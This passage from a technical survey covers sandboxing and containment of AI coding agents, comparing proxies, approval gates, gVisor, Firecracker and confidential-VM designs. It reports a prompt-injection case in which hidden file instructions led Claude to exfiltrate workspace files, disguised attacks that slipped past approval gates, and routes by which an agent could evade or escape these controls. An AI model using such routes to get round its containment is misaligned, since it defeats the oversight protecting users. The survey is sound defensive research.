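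User approval is also a run-time decision, and a weak one if users have to make it often. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users had approved roughly 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Some of those requests were no doubt harmless, so the figure alone does not prove approval fatigue, though Anthropic says that fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The sandbox reduced prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use. The proxy then has to interrupt the user only when a command needs something outside the sandbox boundary.

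The version of Claude Code that runs in the cloud has a second proxy, used only for Git. The sandbox contains a credential that works only with this proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks the credential and the content of the request, for instance whether it goes to the configured branch. It then attaches the real access token and sends the request to GitHub. A hostile test in the sandbox can push unwanted code to that branch, but it cannot steal the token and use it elsewhere.

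### Which parts failed at Anthropic

Anthropic's May account covers three products with different boundaries. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in gVisor, which handles system calls in place of the host's kernel. Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux, and Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) have been dependable, but a proxy that the company wrote itself failed.

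An outside researcher reported the failure in Cowork. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the connection because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to function.

Anthropic now intercepts this traffic with another proxy, which passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's. However, Anthropic says that only the controls enforced outside the guest's kernel would survive an agent that gained root in the virtual machine, so such an agent could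 presumably get around the new check.

Anthropic concludes that custom components are weaker than established ones, but this incident only partly supports that conclusion. The proxy correctly enforced its list of approved destinations, and a well-tested commercial proxy with the same list would also have let the files through. The list could not express the necessary rule that data could go to Anthropic's servers only under the user's own account. Anthropic now describes an approved domain as permission to use every function the domain offers.

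Three other reports are better evidence about custom code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers found that Claude Code processed input from a project before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, an attacker could put a hook in a repository's settings file, and the harness would run the attacker's command at startup. These flaws were in the harness, outside the sandbox, so bubblewrap could not have helped. Anthropic fixed them by delaying the processing until the developer agrees to trust the folder.

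The record of the established parts also calls for caution, because it comes from one company's products and means only that Anthropic knows of no failure there. Researchers found serious flaws in runc and AppArmor, which were also established parts.

Anthropic has also moved Cowork's trusted harness out of the virtual machine, for a practical reason. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not tell the user what was wrong. The harness now runs on the host, and only code execution remains inside. Anthropic says the effect on security is minimal because the virtual machine still confines that code. However, the harness now reads the model's output from outside the boundary, as it does in Claude Code.

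### Each new function adds a parser

A supervisor that only compares an address with a list reads a few bytes in a fixed format. Users soon want more precise rules, and each one requires the trusted process to parse more of what the agent sends.

| Function | Input from the sandbox that trusted code has to interpret | What an attacker could gain from a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Approving hosts | Addresses and host names | Connections to any host |
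| Filtering web requests | Methods, paths, headers and sometimes message bodies | Forbidden requests to approved hosts, or control of the proxy |
| Decrypting web traffic | The encryption protocol, in addition to the requests | The contents of the traffic and the proxy's signing key |
| Inserting credentials | Requests that refer to a stored secret | The secrets themselves |
| Capturing file changes | Paths, links, renames and directory listings | The developer's rights over files |

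OpenShell can allow some requests to a service and refuse others. An example on the project's PyPI page lets an agent read from GitHub's API but not open an issue there. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor also understands GraphQL, a query language for web services, and the Model Context Protocol, which agents use to communicate with MCP servers. In both, reading and writing may use the same address and method, so the supervisor has to parse the message body to tell them apart.

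A supervisor's parser can fail without any memory error. If the supervisor and the destination server interpret an ambiguous request differently, the supervisor approves one action and the server performs another. This resembles the race over memory, except that both sides read the same bytes.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can read only the destination unless it decrypts the traffic. To do that, it presents itself to the command as the real server, using a certificate it has signed itself, and opens its own encrypted connection to the server. The sandboxed programs have to be set up to accept the proxy's signature. Sandlock makes decryption optional and otherwise limits encrypted connections only by address. With decryption turned on, the proxy can enforce rules about HTTP methods and paths, but the trusted code then includes an encryption library that takes input from both the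 command and the outside server. The proxy can also read every password and document that the command sends.

The case for credential insertion is stronger because it keeps the real credential out of the sandbox. OpenShell's supervisor replaces a placeholder with the real credential only after checking the destination and the agent's right to use that credential. The agent can then use a secret without seeing it, much as OpenSSH's monitor signs without revealing its key. An agent that an attacker influences can still make any request the policy allows, so Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from their guarantees.

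The process that parses the agent's requests also holds the secrets, which OpenSSH's split avoids. A designer could divide the supervisor again, so that one process parses the request and another, with a much simpler interface, attaches the secret. Limiting what the secret allows also helps. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

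Copy-on-write files let a developer inspect an agent's changes before keeping or discarding them. Sandlock's supervisor intercepts the calls that open, create, rename or delete files and writes the changes to a separate directory, leaving the originals unchanged. When the command lists a directory, the supervisor merges the original entries with the changed ones. This helps when an agent deletes the wrong file, but the supervisor has to reimplement part of a file system, including the handling of links and renames that caused trouble in runc and bubblewrap. Sandlock can also use a separate file system, BranchFS. The supervisor then handles fewer calls, and the trusted code that interprets file operations moves into BranchFS.

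Sandlock can undo only file changes. If a command sends a web request and the developer later discards the command's changes, the request has still gone out. Wang and Zheng suggest holding such requests in the proxy until the developer accepts the result, which would give the supervisor another job.

### Separating approval from execution

The designs described so far separate the agent from the process that approves its requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) also separates approval from execution. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a human. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate and executor are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules. They take up 1,635 lines of Python, and the policy has 17 rules. Jing's September 2026 study tested them on a Windows machine.

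The division creates a gap between approval and execution in which the check-then-use race can reappear. In Jing's first version, the gate approved a description of the action, and an agent could then replace the file the executor was about to run. The later version binds each approval to a digest of the exact bytes, and the executor recomputes the digest before running them. This raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent. An early version also let an agent use the same approval twice, so each approval now works only once.

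Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults. The main result covers 117 of the 122 disguised actions, because Jing removed five that could not have run on any system.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
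| The four roles together | 30.8% |
| The four roles with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the four roles. Many of these spelled a forbidden path differently, or reached the file through a Python function instead of a shell command. A gate that reads requests has to recognise every variant, while the operating system only has to check which file the program tries to change.

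For comparison, Jing also asked three language models to judge a sample of the cases and told them to require approval for anything dangerous. They permitted 78.1 per cent of the openly dangerous operations. This figure counts requests for approval as permission, because the study assumes that an agent left alone would approve them itself. The models were asked about the same case five times, and gave the same answer every time in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

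The full system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The original count was 11, but five of those were read operations that Jing's software had treated as writes. The gate refused none of the normal tasks. The six refusals occurred because the gate's policy allowed work in the temporary folder and the sandbox's policy did not.

The 7.7 per cent figure has a serious weakness, which the paper discloses. It comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave, because Jing did not run every case in the real sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks for real. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 had an effect, or 7.6 per cent. The model had also predicted five successes among the 94 attacks, but they were not the five that succeeded. The model and the real sandbox agreed on 89.4 per cent of the attacks only because most were counted as failures in both.

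Three of the five real successes deleted files inside the workspace, and a fourth was unclear because the agent had created files for itself. The fifth was a genuine escape. In Jing's model, a sandbox that blocks writes outside the workspace also blocks deletions there. The real sandbox blocked those deletions only on the disk volume that contained the workspace. On another volume, it let the agent delete a file and reported no error.

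## Shared kernels, user-space kernels and virtual machines as the boundary

Jing's escape came through the operating system's part of the sandbox, which had stopped most of the attacks the approval process missed. Launchers, proxies and approval gates all depend on this layer, which in most agent sandboxes is the kernel of the machine the agent runs on. Some designs put a second kernel or a virtual machine between the agent and that kernel. Tracing a single file read shows how much trusted code each design involves. Suppose the test suite reads a data file in the project folder, and the developer wants to keep the tests from reading the SSH key.

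### The host kernel

In a sandbox built by bubblewrap or runc, the test suite's system call goes straight to the host kernel. A seccomp filter may first check whether the command is allowed to make that call. The kernel then looks up the path in the command's private file tree and checks permissions, including any Landlock rules. In a Docker container, the lookup usually goes through overlayfs, which combines several directories into one tree. A file system such as ext4 locates the data on the disk, and the disk driver fetches it unless the page cache, which holds recently used file data, already has a copy.

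All this code runs with full power over the machine, so a serious flaw in any part of it can expose the SSH key. A flaw in kernel code unrelated to files can also expose the key if the command can reach that code. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents, raises the usual objection to containers, that they share a kernel and so a kernel bug affects all of them.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. This program, the Sentry, carries out most of Linux's system calls itself. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When the test suite opens the data file, gVisor redirects the call to the Sentry. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), it does this with either seccomp or the processor's virtualisation features, and neither method starts a guest operating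 system.

gVisor's documentation stresses that the Sentry does not pass system calls through to the host kernel. It does make some of its own, and a seccomp filter limits it to a short list. gVisor's *Security Model* presents these as the two principles of the design: intercept the application's requests, then minimise what the Sentry itself can request.

The Sentry manages processes, memory and network connections, but the data file is on the host's disk. Originally, the Sentry sent a request to a separate process called the Gofer, which opened the file and returned either its contents or an open file descriptor. gVisor (2023) explains that the designers assume an attacker may take over the Sentry, because it shares an execution context with the untrusted program. Google also wanted sandboxes to use remote file systems that require credentials, and a process as exposed as the Sentry should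 not hold them. OpenSSH keeps its host key away from the worker for the same reason.

Sending every such request to the Gofer was slow, so since 2023 the Sentry has opened files itself by default. The Gofer gives it descriptors for the container's directories, and the Sentry opens the data file relative to one of them. It then makes an ordinary read call, and the host kernel's file system, page cache and disk driver do the same work as for a container. According to gVisor's documentation, the Sentry's own file tree is always empty, so the Sentry cannot name any file outside the directories it received.

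An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore gets the project files but needs another flaw to reach the SSH key. However, the 2023 change gave the exposed process more to do. The Sentry's filter allowed 53 host system calls in late 2019 (68 if the sandbox used the host's networking code) and 84 in a 2026 test. Opening files directly probably accounts for part of that growth, though gVisor gained other features in those years.

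gVisor does not necessarily make a private copy of a host file, as *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* points out. Two sandboxes that read the same file can end up using the same host memory, so one may be able to learn from timing what the other has read. gVisor's documentation acknowledges that its file sharing does not rule out such side channels.

Current agents run in gVisor without much trouble. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, set up three agents in separate sandboxes, including OpenClaw with a web browser. One agent could start Docker containers in another gVisor sandbox. They note that root inside gVisor has no root-like power over the host. Their setup also enabled access to the graphics processors and the host's sockets, and each of these options lets the sandbox reach host code, such as the graphics driver, that gVisor would otherwise block.

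### Firecracker

Firecracker runs each workload in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. According to *SideKernel* (2026), AWS Lambda, AWS Fargate, and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox all use Firecracker.

When the test suite reads the data file, its system call goes to the guest kernel, which looks up the path in its own file system. If the data isn't in the guest's page cache, the guest kernel has to read it from the virtual disk, which Firecracker simulates. The guest's disk driver writes a request into memory that it shares with Firecracker, then sends a signal. KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, passes the signal to Firecracker. Firecracker checks the request and reads the data from a host file that represents the whole virtual disk. The host's file system, page cache and disk driver handle that read.

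The host receives requests for positions on a disk, not file names, so it cannot allow one file and refuse another. Whoever prepares the virtual disk protects the SSH key by leaving it off. This design also prevents the kind of mistake that affected runc and bubblewrap, in which a launcher followed a link to the wrong file, at least while the virtual machine is running. However, somebody has to copy the project onto the disk and the agent's changes back out.

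The set of simulated devices is called the device model, and each device contains code that interprets requests from a possibly hostile guest. A general-purpose program such as QEMU simulates many kinds of hardware, while Firecracker simulates little more than a disk, a network card and a vsock, which is a socket that connects programs in the guest with programs on the host. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker because its device model is small and because the vsock lets the host expose only selected channels.

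The host code that must still be correct consists of the Firecracker process, KVM, the kernel code behind the virtual disk and network card, and the jailer, which uses root rights to set up each machine. *SideKernel* argues that with a microVM "the host's kernel is not reachable". The guest cannot make system calls directly to the host kernel, but it can still cause KVM and Firecracker to run host kernel code.

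A well-confined Sentry or Firecracker process is outside the TCB for the SSH key, because the host kernel denies it access to the key even if an attacker takes over the process. The host kernel remains in the TCB. gVisor and Firecracker mainly reduce the host kernel's attack surface by preventing the test suite from making arbitrary system calls to it, so an attacker usually needs two flaws instead of one.

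This advantage disappears if an installation fails to confine the process. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products for running AI-generated code, each with its default settings. Self-hosted E2B ran Firecracker as the host's root user with every capability, although a seccomp filter still limited its system calls. An attacker who took over that process would be much closer to the key than one who took over a process whose privileges the jailer had removed.

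### How much of the host kernel each boundary uses

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines ran under each design. They ran four small workloads, covering computation, networking, memory and file writing, for ten minutes each. To reduce noise, they ignored lines that ran no more often than on an idle machine.

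| Setup in 2020 | System calls the filter allowed | Host kernel lines executed |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | No filter | 63,163 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |
| Linux container | All except 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |

gVisor had a far stricter filter than the container but used slightly more kernel code. Its file operations still went through overlayfs and ext4 on the host. Much of the extra code was in functions that unisolated programs also use, where gVisor and Firecracker triggered additional branches. Both also needed KVM in these tests, and Firecracker ran about 6,000 lines of KVM's processor-specific code during the computation workload alone.

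The systems differed widely in how often they ran the kernel code. In the memory workload, the container called the kernel's main memory-mapping function more than a million times, compared with 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 for Firecracker. gVisor's Sentry requests memory in large blocks and divides them up itself, while Firecracker makes nearly all its requests at startup.

Line counts are a poor measure of security. In the row for no isolation, a program running directly on the host used the least kernel code, even though it was the least confined. The counts cover only the code that harmless workloads needed, while a hostile program can try anything the filter permits. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that small benchmarks give only a hint about security.

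*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) scored each platform by the host kernel functions it called, with more weight on functions that attackers were more likely to exploit. Firecracker called into the host kernel most often of all the platforms, and gVisor also scored worse than ordinary containers. Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM program with a design similar to Firecracker's, made very few calls, possibly because it was still unfinished. According to the paper, the score measures only the width of the interface and ignores how many barriers an attacker has to cross.

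*Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) measures what neighbouring sandboxes share by running two copies of a program side by side and counting the kernel locks that both copies use. The kernel uses these locks to stop two processes from changing the same data at once.

| Program | Two runc containers | Two gVisor sandboxes | Two Firecracker machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | 4.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
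| Graph analysis | 8.33 | 5 | 1.33 |
| Video conversion | 15 | 8 | 3.66 |

These averages fit the expected order much better. The remaining shared locks mostly protected the code that allocates memory and the file system's journal, which records changes in progress. Even separate virtual machines can therefore delay each other when their data reaches the host's disk. The study measures interference between workloads on the same host, which is only indirectly related to whether an agent can escape its sandbox.

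More recently, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted how many different system calls each product's host process made to the host kernel on one Linux server, first during a trivial command and then while Python loaded two large libraries.

| Product and engine | Trivial command | Python libraries | Seccomp filter on the host process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | 5 | 8 | On 32 of 33 threads |
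| E2B, Firecracker | 13 | 13 | 55 calls allowed |
| Microsandbox, libkrun | 22 | 25 | None |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 calls allowed |
| Daytona, runc | 57 | 62 | None |

Virtual machines now rank ahead of gVisor, and gVisor ahead of containers. This does not overturn the 2020 result, because the number of different system calls is a poor measure of how much code lies behind each one. For example, Firecracker reaches all of KVM through a single system call. Some of the differences come from the products rather than the type of boundary. Daytona runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off the default filter, so its row does not represent containers in general.

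The same study checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that have figured in past exploits. gVisor allowed 5, E2B 7, Microsandbox and Daytona 11 each, and Arrakis 12. Ranking the sandboxes by these counts alone would be misleading, because the features don't all belong to the same kernel. In a microVM they belong to the guest's kernel, so a program that exploits one is still inside the virtual machine, whereas in Daytona's containers they belong to the host's kernel.

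Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four runc vulnerabilities published in the two years to May 20, 2026, and all four could help a program escape. gVisor had three, none of them an escape. The only escape in its longer record was a 2018 gap in its seccomp filter that let a sandbox rename host files. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each, and three of those four could contribute to an escape. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 vulnerabilities in the same period, though most would not be reachable from any one sandbox.

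Two of the microVM flaws were memory errors in code that handles requests from the guest. Firecracker's was in the code that connects its simulated devices to the guest. Cloud Hypervisor's was in the simulated disk, on the path the test suite's data file would take, and according to the project's own advisory, an attacker could use it for a full escape. The counts of published flaws are too small to rank the programs, and a low count can mean that few people have looked, so the study does not rank libkrun, which has none.

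In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2026, Dinaburg reported that developers can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain an agent with advanced hacking skills.

### Airlock's two confidential VMs

Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues presented in November 2026, assumes that the agent has already taken over its whole virtual machine, including the kernel. It also assumes that the host may be hostile and may cooperate with the agent.

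A confidential virtual machine (VM) protects the host from the guest, as an ordinary VM does, but the processor also stops the host's operating system from reading or changing the guest's private memory. Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), relies on a small piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, to control what memory each confidential VM can use. The host still supplies memory and processor time, so it can slow a confidential VM down or stop it.

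Airlock runs an agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs, because sharing one would protect both from the host but leave the supervisor exposed to the agent. The workload VM contains the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker, the unprivileged process that forwards the agent's network requests. The Airlock VM contains the supervisor, the gateway and the compute driver. The workload VM has no usable disk or network card of its own, only a simulated file system and a simulated socket, which programs in the Airlock VM serve.

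*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses confidential computing for a different purpose, to give regulators evidence of how an agent behaved. It runs the agent's control logic in an Intel confidential VM, and a reference monitor checks each tool call against a plan for the task. KNOX also treats the host as untrusted, but its assumed attacker can only manipulate the outside content that the agent reads, whereas Airlock's can run any code in the agent's VM.

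A file read in Airlock takes this route:

1. The test suite asks the workload VM's kernel for the data file, and the kernel returns the data at once if it already has a copy.
2. Otherwise the kernel writes a request into memory that only the two confidential VMs share.
3. The firmware signals the Airlock VM without involving the host.
4. The file backend, a process in the Airlock VM, passes the request to a policy engine, which allows or refuses it.
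5. If the engine agrees, the backend asks the Airlock VM's own Linux kernel to read the file from the disk, and places the contents in the shared memory.

The policy decision depends on the processor, the firmware, the backend, the policy engine and the Airlock VM's kernel, but not on the workload VM's kernel or the host. To set this up, each VM submits a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial software. The firmware checks that the policies agree, gives the two VMs exclusive use of the shared memory and removes any memory the workload shares with the host. Neither VM can change its policy afterwards.

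### What Airlock guarantees

If the trusted parts work, a compromised workload VM cannot violate the Airlock VM's policy on reading files, writing files or opening connections. The workload VM never holds the real credentials, because the supervisor inserts them into approved requests. The host cannot read or alter what the two VMs send each other.

The file guarantee is limited because the policy engine has different rules for different users but relies on the workload VM's kernel to identify the user in each request. An attacker who controlled that kernel could presumably label a request as coming from root and get whatever access the startup rules allow root, instead of the narrower access in the developer's policy. The backend serves only one directory and does not follow links out of it, so the SSH key is safe as long as nobody puts it in that directory.

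Airlock also keeps an audit log outside the machine, in a Microsoft service where the Airlock VM can add records but not change them. If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM, the earlier records survive, except for some from the last few seconds. New encrypted web connections have to wait until the service has stored a record of them, so their records are not among those lost.

Removing the host from the trusted set leaves some risks. CCA does not protect data on the disk, so a hostile host might read it or replace it with an older version. Abdollahi and colleagues have built a prototype that combines Airlock with ShieldFS, a separate file system that encrypts stored data and detects such replacements. The workload VM still hands control to the host when it uses certain simulated device registers, and it could encode information in the values or timing of those accesses. The guarantees also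 exclude denial of service and physical attacks.

### Speed and the prototype

No commercial processor with CCA was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues built two prototypes. They used QEMU, which simulates the missing processor features, to check that Airlock worked. They measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a development board whose chip lacks CCA's hardware protection, which software called OpenCCA imitated. The timings are therefore approximate, and nobody has yet tested Airlock's isolation on hardware that enforces it.

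They had OpenClaw carry out 12 tasks six times in each configuration, with a model running on OpenAI's servers.

| Average per task | OpenShell in one confidential VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Model calls | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |

The user notices little of the 33 per cent increase because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. A faster model would make the local delay more noticeable. Local system time rose by 57 per cent in tasks that used the network heavily, against 8 per cent in tasks that mainly used the disk. These results exclude the audit log, which raised the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11 per cent above the original. The original already ran in a confidential VM, so the comparison measures the overhead of adding the second VM, not the full overhead of moving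 from an ordinary machine.

Large transfers between the two VMs slowed the most, with socket throughput 51 to 70 per cent lower than between two processes in one VM, although very short messages arrived slightly faster. File operations generally slowed by no more than 14 per cent, but throughput fell by 35 per cent for a program that waited for each small write to reach the disk.

### How small is Airlock's trusted base?

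Abdollahi and colleagues set out to provide this isolation with a small TCB. They list the code they added, which comes to 12,610 lines.

| Added part | Firmware | Airlock VM | Guest Linux kernel | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between the VMs | 629 | | 1,374 | 12 |
| Code shared by both devices | | 1,102 | 931 | 226 |
| File device | | 2,201 | 41 | 228 |
| Socket device | | 1,189 | 126 | 213 |
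| File policy engine | | 552 | | |
| Audit log | | 1,731 | | |
| OpenShell integration | | 2,055 | | |
| Total | 629 | 8,830 | 2,472 | 679 |

The firmware and the Airlock VM contain 9,459 of these lines, or three quarters, and the guarantees depend on all of them working. The guarantees probably depend on the signal driver's 1,374 lines too, since the Airlock VM's kernel also has to handle signals.

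Airlock's trusted additions are small, but they add to a large amount of existing trusted code. The Airlock VM runs a complete Linux kernel, the OpenShell supervisor with its web parsers, the gateway and several other services. Abdollahi and colleagues list these as trusted but don't give their total size. For comparison, the older Linux kernel in the 2020 study had about 85 times as many lines as Airlock's trusted additions.

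Measured by the size of the trusted code, Airlock largely replaces one Linux kernel with another. The new kernel has much less to do, because it runs only Airlock's own services, while a developer's host kernel also runs browsers, editors and everything else on the machine. The agent cannot make system calls to the new kernel, and its VM can send only file requests, socket packets and calls to the firmware.

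Even so, hostile input reaches the trusted kernel more directly than this list suggests. By default, the kernel handles the socket packets because that was faster on the test board, although an ordinary process in the Airlock VM could do it instead. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list two recent memory errors in Linux's code for this type of socket that could each give a local program more privileges. Neither is known to be exploitable across Airlock's boundary, but both were in the same family of kernel code.

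The supervisor, the file backend and the audit service are separate processes, but they share that one kernel. An attacker who took over the kernel would have the real credentials and could turn off every check. Only the log records already stored elsewhere would be beyond the attacker's reach. A smaller kernel such as seL4, which has a mathematical proof of correctness, would reduce this risk, but Airlock's socket device currently uses a component of the Linux kernel.

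## How the trusted base is counted and why it grows

Airlock's trusted base is small if one counts only the code its designers added, but large if one includes the Linux kernel it relies on. The smaller count is useful to a reviewer who has to read the new code, but the count that includes the kernel is closer to the amount of code that must work for the agent's credentials to be safe.

*MicroHasTEE* (2026), which presents a system for running Haskell programs directly on small Arm processors, counts the lines of code in its trusted base. The project's own code is 4,548 lines. The Haskell runtime system adds 8,644 and the base library 13,258, for a total of 26,450, nearly six times the project's own code. The total leaves out the C compiler, C library, linker and assembler, which are also part of the trusted base. The library figure is deliberately high because it covers every module the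 compiler loads, including definitions it later discards.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) uses a narrower rule to count the trusted code in Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a macOS sandbox for coding agents. In ZTAC, the agent can do almost nothing except send requests to a broker, a trusted program that opens files, starts other programs and makes web requests for the agent. Commey counts 3,164 trusted lines, excluding blank lines, comments, tests and libraries. But the broker relies on outside libraries for signatures, hashing, text patterns and web requests, and a flaw in any of them could matter as much as a flaw in the broker. The difference between this figure and MicroHasTEE's larger total mostly reflects the different counting rules.

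### Five measures

Designers usually give line counts because they are easy to produce and roughly indicate how long a review will take. Four other measures cover things that a line count misses.

| Measure | What it helps to estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of trusted code | Reviewing time and the number of flaws | Some lines are much harder to get right than others |
| Code reachable from the sandbox | How much a hostile command can attack | Flaws that take effect during setup, before the command runs |
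| Width of the interface | How many kinds of request need checking | One request can carry a very complicated structure |
| Privileges held | The damage after a takeover | How likely a takeover is |
| Number of dependencies | How many outside groups can introduce a flaw | The size and quality of each dependency |

These measures can rank the same designs in nearly opposite orders. Of the five sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, Arrakis did best on the number of different system calls to the host and worst on the number of risky kernel features within reach, while gVisor came fourth on system calls and first on kernel features. One of the 12 risky features within reach in Arrakis is the device for the processor's virtualisation features, which the default guest system lets ordinary programs open. Andronchik and Lokhmakov sent this device three read-only queries and got real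 answers, so a program in the guest could probably create virtual machines of its own.

On these figures, a buyer would choose Arrakis if worried about how the virtual machine program uses the host kernel, and gVisor if worried about what hostile code can try inside the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov add that a small attack surface limits which code an attacker can reach but not how many bugs that code contains.

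### The arithmetic of flaws

A simple model shows why designers care about the number of lines. Suppose the trusted code has N thousand lines and an average of d exploitable flaws per thousand lines, so the expected number of flaws is Nd. If each line independently has a small chance, d/1000, of containing a flaw, the chance that the code has none is (1 − d/1000)<sup>1000N</sup>. For small d, this is almost exactly e<sup>−Nd</sup>.

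Nobody knows the value of d for sandbox software, so the values here are illustrative. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites estimates of between 0.5 and 6 faults of all kinds per thousand lines. Most faults are of no use to an attacker. If code has one fault per thousand lines, d is 0.01 when one fault in a hundred is exploitable and 0.1 when one in ten is.

| Trusted code | Expected flaws, d = 0.01 | Chance of none | Expected flaws, d = 0.1 | Chance of none |
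|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, 7,000 lines (about the size of Sandlock) | 0.07 | 93% | 0.7 | 50% |
| Undivided agent runtime, 100,000 lines | 1 | 37% | 10 | 0.005% |
| Linux kernel, 26 million lines in 2018 | 260 | Practically zero | 2,600 | Practically zero |

The kernel's figure is too high for any one machine, because each machine uses only some of the drivers and file systems in the source code. But at the lower density, even the 806,318 lines of kernel code that Anjali and colleagues examined in 2020 would contain about eight exploitable flaws, and the chance of there being none would be 0.03 per cent.

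The model also suggests that shrinking the runtime is more worthwhile than shrinking the kernel. Halving the 100,000-line runtime would raise its chance of having no flaws from 37 to 61 per cent at the lower density. Halving the kernel would still leave 130 expected flaws, and an attacker needs only one. For code that large, it helps more to keep hostile code from reaching most of it or to put another barrier in front of it.

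Privilege separation shrinks the trusted base by moving code out of it. Suppose developers split a 100,000-line runtime, moving 90,000 lines into a worker without special rights and keeping 10,000 in a privileged monitor. They also add 2,000 lines to the monitor to check the worker's requests. At 0.01 flaws per 1,000 lines, the expected number of flaws in privileged code falls from 1 to 0.12, and the chance that this code has no flaws rises from 37 to 89 per cent. The added lines raise the expected number of flaws in the whole program slightly, from 1 to 1.02.

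An attacker who can send input only to the worker now needs a flaw in both parts. The worker has a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one flaw, and the monitor has an 11 per cent chance. If flaws in the two parts are independent, the chance that both contain one is about 7 per cent, compared with a 63 per cent chance that the undivided runtime contains one.

These figures assume that the runtime's developers can move nine tenths of its code out of the privileged part. OpenSSH's developers left about a third of their code privileged. With that proportion and the same 2,000 added lines, the runtime's monitor would have a 71 per cent chance of containing no flaw.

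### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real flaw densities may be far higher than those in the table, at least in new code. While building a test suite for ZTAC and reviewing its code, Commey found eight flaws in the 3,164 lines. One only broke a Git command, but the other seven weakened the protection. Those seven amount to about 2.2 per thousand lines, more than 20 times the higher value of d. At that rate, a 7,000-line supervisor would have about 15. Commey was examining a prototype with full knowledge of its design and fixed every flaw found, so the density in released software could be much lower. Still, the result suggests that 3,000 lines may not be few enough to be safe.

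Flaws are spread unevenly through a program. In all seven of ZTAC's security flaws, one part of the system approved a name, such as a file path, and another part then applied that name to something else. The code that interprets names therefore deserved much more suspicion than its share of the lines would suggest. Moving the easy nine tenths of a program out of the monitor may leave most of the flaws inside it.

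Errors also come in clusters, because the same people make the same mistake repeatedly. ZTAC is meant to prevent confusion between names and objects, yet its author introduced that confusion seven times. Clustering makes e<sup>−Nd</sup> a poor estimate of the chance of having no flaws, even when the average density is right. For example, if half of all 100,000-line runtimes had no flaws and the other half had a density of 0.02, the average would still be 0.01, but 57 per cent of runtimes would be free of flaws, not the 37 per cent the formula gives.

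When a program is split into a monitor and a worker, clustering of flaws weakens the claim that an attacker needs two separate ones. A team that writes both parts may build the same misunderstanding into each, and if both parts use the same library to parse messages, they share its bugs. In the worst case, every flawed monitor is paired with a flawed worker, and the 7 per cent becomes 11 per cent.

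The model also omits flaws that belong to no single component. In one such flaw in ZTAC, the broker sent a request to a human for review if the requested file had a second name, but the sandbox around programs that the broker started matched files only by name. Such a program could therefore read a protected file under its other name without approval, even though the broker and the sandbox each followed their own rules. Splitting a system creates more boundaries where this can happen.

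### Would a smaller kernel have helped Linux?

Biggs and colleagues tested the case for small trusted bases by asking what each of the 115 Linux vulnerabilities that the standard scoring system rated critical as of late 2017 would have done in an operating system built on a microkernel. A microkernel keeps only basic functions, such as memory management and message passing, in the kernel. The seL4 microkernel, for example, has about 9,000 lines of code. Drivers, file systems and networking run as separate processes called servers, each with only the rights it needs, which extends privilege separation to the whole operating system.

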